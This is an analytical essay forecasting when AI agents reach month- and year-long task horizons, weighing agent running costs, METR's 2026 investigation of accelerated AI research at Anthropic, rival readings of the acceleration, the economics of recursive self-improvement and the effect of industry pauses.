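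Rising costs could mean that agents become able to do month-long projects before they are worth using for them. Suppose an agent costs 5% of a person's wage on tasks at its 16-hour horizon, and that this percentage doubles whenever the horizon doubles. The agent would then cost about half as much as the person at a horizon of one work-month, and six times as much at one work-year. But the price of a given level of ability falls over time. If it fell by 90% a year, the cost of the agent with a work-year horizon would match the person's wage after nine or ten months.

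AI companies will probably pay more than most customers, since faster research is worth a lot to them and they buy computing power at cost. But their bills are growing quickly. dprkay reads a chart from OpenAI as showing that a researcher at the 90th percentile of use spent $7,500 a day on model output by mid-August 2026, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if the cost to OpenAI is only a tenth of that, five more doublings would bring it to $24,000 per researcher per day. dprkay estimates that cheaper models might postpone the problem by only a few months.

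### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Compute, reinforcement learning and running costs are all reasons to expect growth to slow eventually. The main reason to expect faster growth is that AI may already be speeding up AI research. METR's investigation at Anthropic is the best evidence for this.

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their report on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic gave them data on training and compute, shared results for unreleased models, and let them interview its staff. Their main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges overall that Anthropic improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October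 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had reported in the documentation for its model Haiku 5.5, because METR's includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three of them, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best estimate, which it calls very uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. One reason to believe that AI plays a large part is that the acceleration seems to begin around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code alone for hours, as Rodriguez notes in *AI is now building AI twice as fast*. New staff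 or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers these estimates very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's speed-up is not the company's. If AI made half of the research work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the research as a whole would go only 1.8 times as fast.

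The public can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the roughly 100-page report. METR concedes that readers have to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

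METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic had written that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, which was only just true: Rodriguez reports that METR calculated 1.97 from the private numbers. Anthropic had promised stronger security and monitoring once it made two years of progress in one, and it later said in a stock-market filing that it had crossed that threshold.

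### One large model, catching up, or more money

Ord instead attributes part of the index's faster rise to Claude Mythos Preview's training run, which was much larger than those of earlier models. Larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability, and once he allows for it, the index rises only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Anthropic's figures give this some support. When the company released Claude Opus 4.7, it placed that model one point above the old trend and Mythos almost six points above. At the old rate of 13.6 points a year, six points are about five months of progress.

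dprkay redrew the chart in several ways. A jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits the points well, and starting the faster growth ten weeks after the jump, to give researchers time to put Mythos to use, gives 1.69. But if Mythos used unusually much compute, it is puzzling that METR rules out compute as the cause. One way to reconcile the two is that the training run for Mythos was in line with the long-term growth of compute while Opus 4.7 used less than the trend would suggest.

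Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the index was never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its evidence that Anthropic didn't redact. He is probably right, since Rodriguez reports that the redacted evidence made METR take the twofold figure more seriously. But the index is most of the evidence available to people outside METR and Anthropic, and a jump explains part of it.

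The table shows the wait from April 2026 under each reading. It assumes that the horizon had been doubling every four months before the acceleration and that its growth speeds up exactly as much as the index's.

| Growth of the index compared with the old rate | Implied doubling time | Wait for a work-month | Wait for a work-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 months | 13.5 months | 27.9 months |
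| 1.4 times (Ord) | 2.9 months | 9.7 months | 19.9 months |
| 1.63 times (dprkay) | 2.5 months | 8.3 months | 17.1 months |
| 1.9 times (METR) | 2.1 months | 7.1 months | 14.7 months |

In the table's last row, the horizon passes a work-month in early November 2026, the same week that METR published its report. Nobody has published a measured horizon close to that long. The index is not a time horizon, so the table is reliable only if the two move together. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the improvement in real work. The index may also understate that improvement. Rodriguez points out that the growth of Anthropic's mathematics scores has hardly sped up, in a year when AI helped to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

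Anthropic may also have been catching up with other companies. Its speed-up looks smaller when measured against their models instead of its own earlier ones, and METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to find reasons to doubt it, but ended up convinced.

More spending may explain part of the acceleration. METR excluded faster growth in training compute, but a company can also spend more on experiments, data and people. Two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mention hiring, and one calls it the most important factor. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows 1.5- to 2-fold a year. Companies have also had more money to spend. According to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, on Benjamin Todd's Substack, the revenue of leading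 AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. If spending explains much of the faster progress, that progress will last only while spending keeps growing, which makes it a much weaker basis for a forecast than research that speeds itself up.

These objections lower METR's estimate, but not to zero. On Ord's reading, growth is still 40% faster than before, and METR's own range starts at 30%. But a forecaster who adds this gain to the current trend risks counting it twice. The fast doubling times of 2026 already include the effect of whatever help AI gave to the people who built those models, so only help beyond that level is a reason to forecast even shorter ones.

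### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

Whether the feedback between better AI and faster research speeds up or fades depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. "The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement", by two METR researchers and seven other economists, sets out simple models of this process. Its purpose is to learn whether to expect capabilities to accelerate (METR, 2026).

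The usual measure is the return to research effort, r (unrelated to the r in the formula for shrinking doublings). If r is above 1, each improvement in AI adds enough research labour to produce the next one faster, and if it is below 1, progress slows. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If r stayed at those levels after AI had fully automated research, and there were no other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They add that the productivity gains from current systems are below the threshold that would set off this acceleration, though probably approaching it.

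Tadepalli splits the condition in two. Agents have to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, and they have to become efficient enough for a fixed stock of computers to support a growing automated workforce. The returns to each have to exceed 1. His central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks, based on METR's time horizons, and 1.07 for efficiency. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against reading this as a probability.

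In Tadepalli's simulations, learning exactly how fast time horizons grow would remove almost none of the uncertainty about an explosion, while learning how fast agents become cheaper to run would remove 45% of it. Better measurements of time horizons could therefore show when agents will be able to do month-long projects without showing much about what happens afterwards.

Practical limits could also slow the trend. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more. If time horizons doubled every two months, they would almost triple during a three-month run, and each new model would have to improve on the last by that much to keep up. Companies can partly avoid this problem by repeatedly training a finished model further. The supply of text on the internet is also growing too slowly to support even the current pace beyond 2028, although models can generate their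 own training data for tasks with a clear test of success. METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and found none that it expected to matter within 12 months. It is not confident in this conclusion, and its view changed several times as it received more data.

### Pauses in training and release

People can also decide to slow down, and a curve fitted to past models can't predict that. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release. In September, it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters.

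A pause in training and a pause in release affect the trend differently. A two-week training pause delays progress by at most two weeks, or about an eighth of a doubling if horizons double every four months. If another company has the best model, the pause may not delay the frontier at all. Holding back a finished model has no direct effect on what AI can do inside the company, but it does affect METR's chart, which plots models by announcement date. If every leading company withheld its new models for six months, the chart would stay flat while internal horizons, at a four-month doubling time, grew almost threefold. A forecaster who saw only the chart might think growth was starting to level off in an S-shaped curve.

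A lasting agreement to slow AI development would lengthen the doubling time. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", KSL reports. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

The effect of a slowdown would depend more on how long it lasted than on its announcement. If companies agreed at the start of 2027 to halve the pace for one year and then returned to a four-month doubling time, agents would reach a work-year horizon six months late. If companies kept to half the pace indefinitely, agents would reach it 19 months late, in March 2030. A forecaster accounting for such an agreement has to estimate separately how likely it is and whether companies would keep to it.
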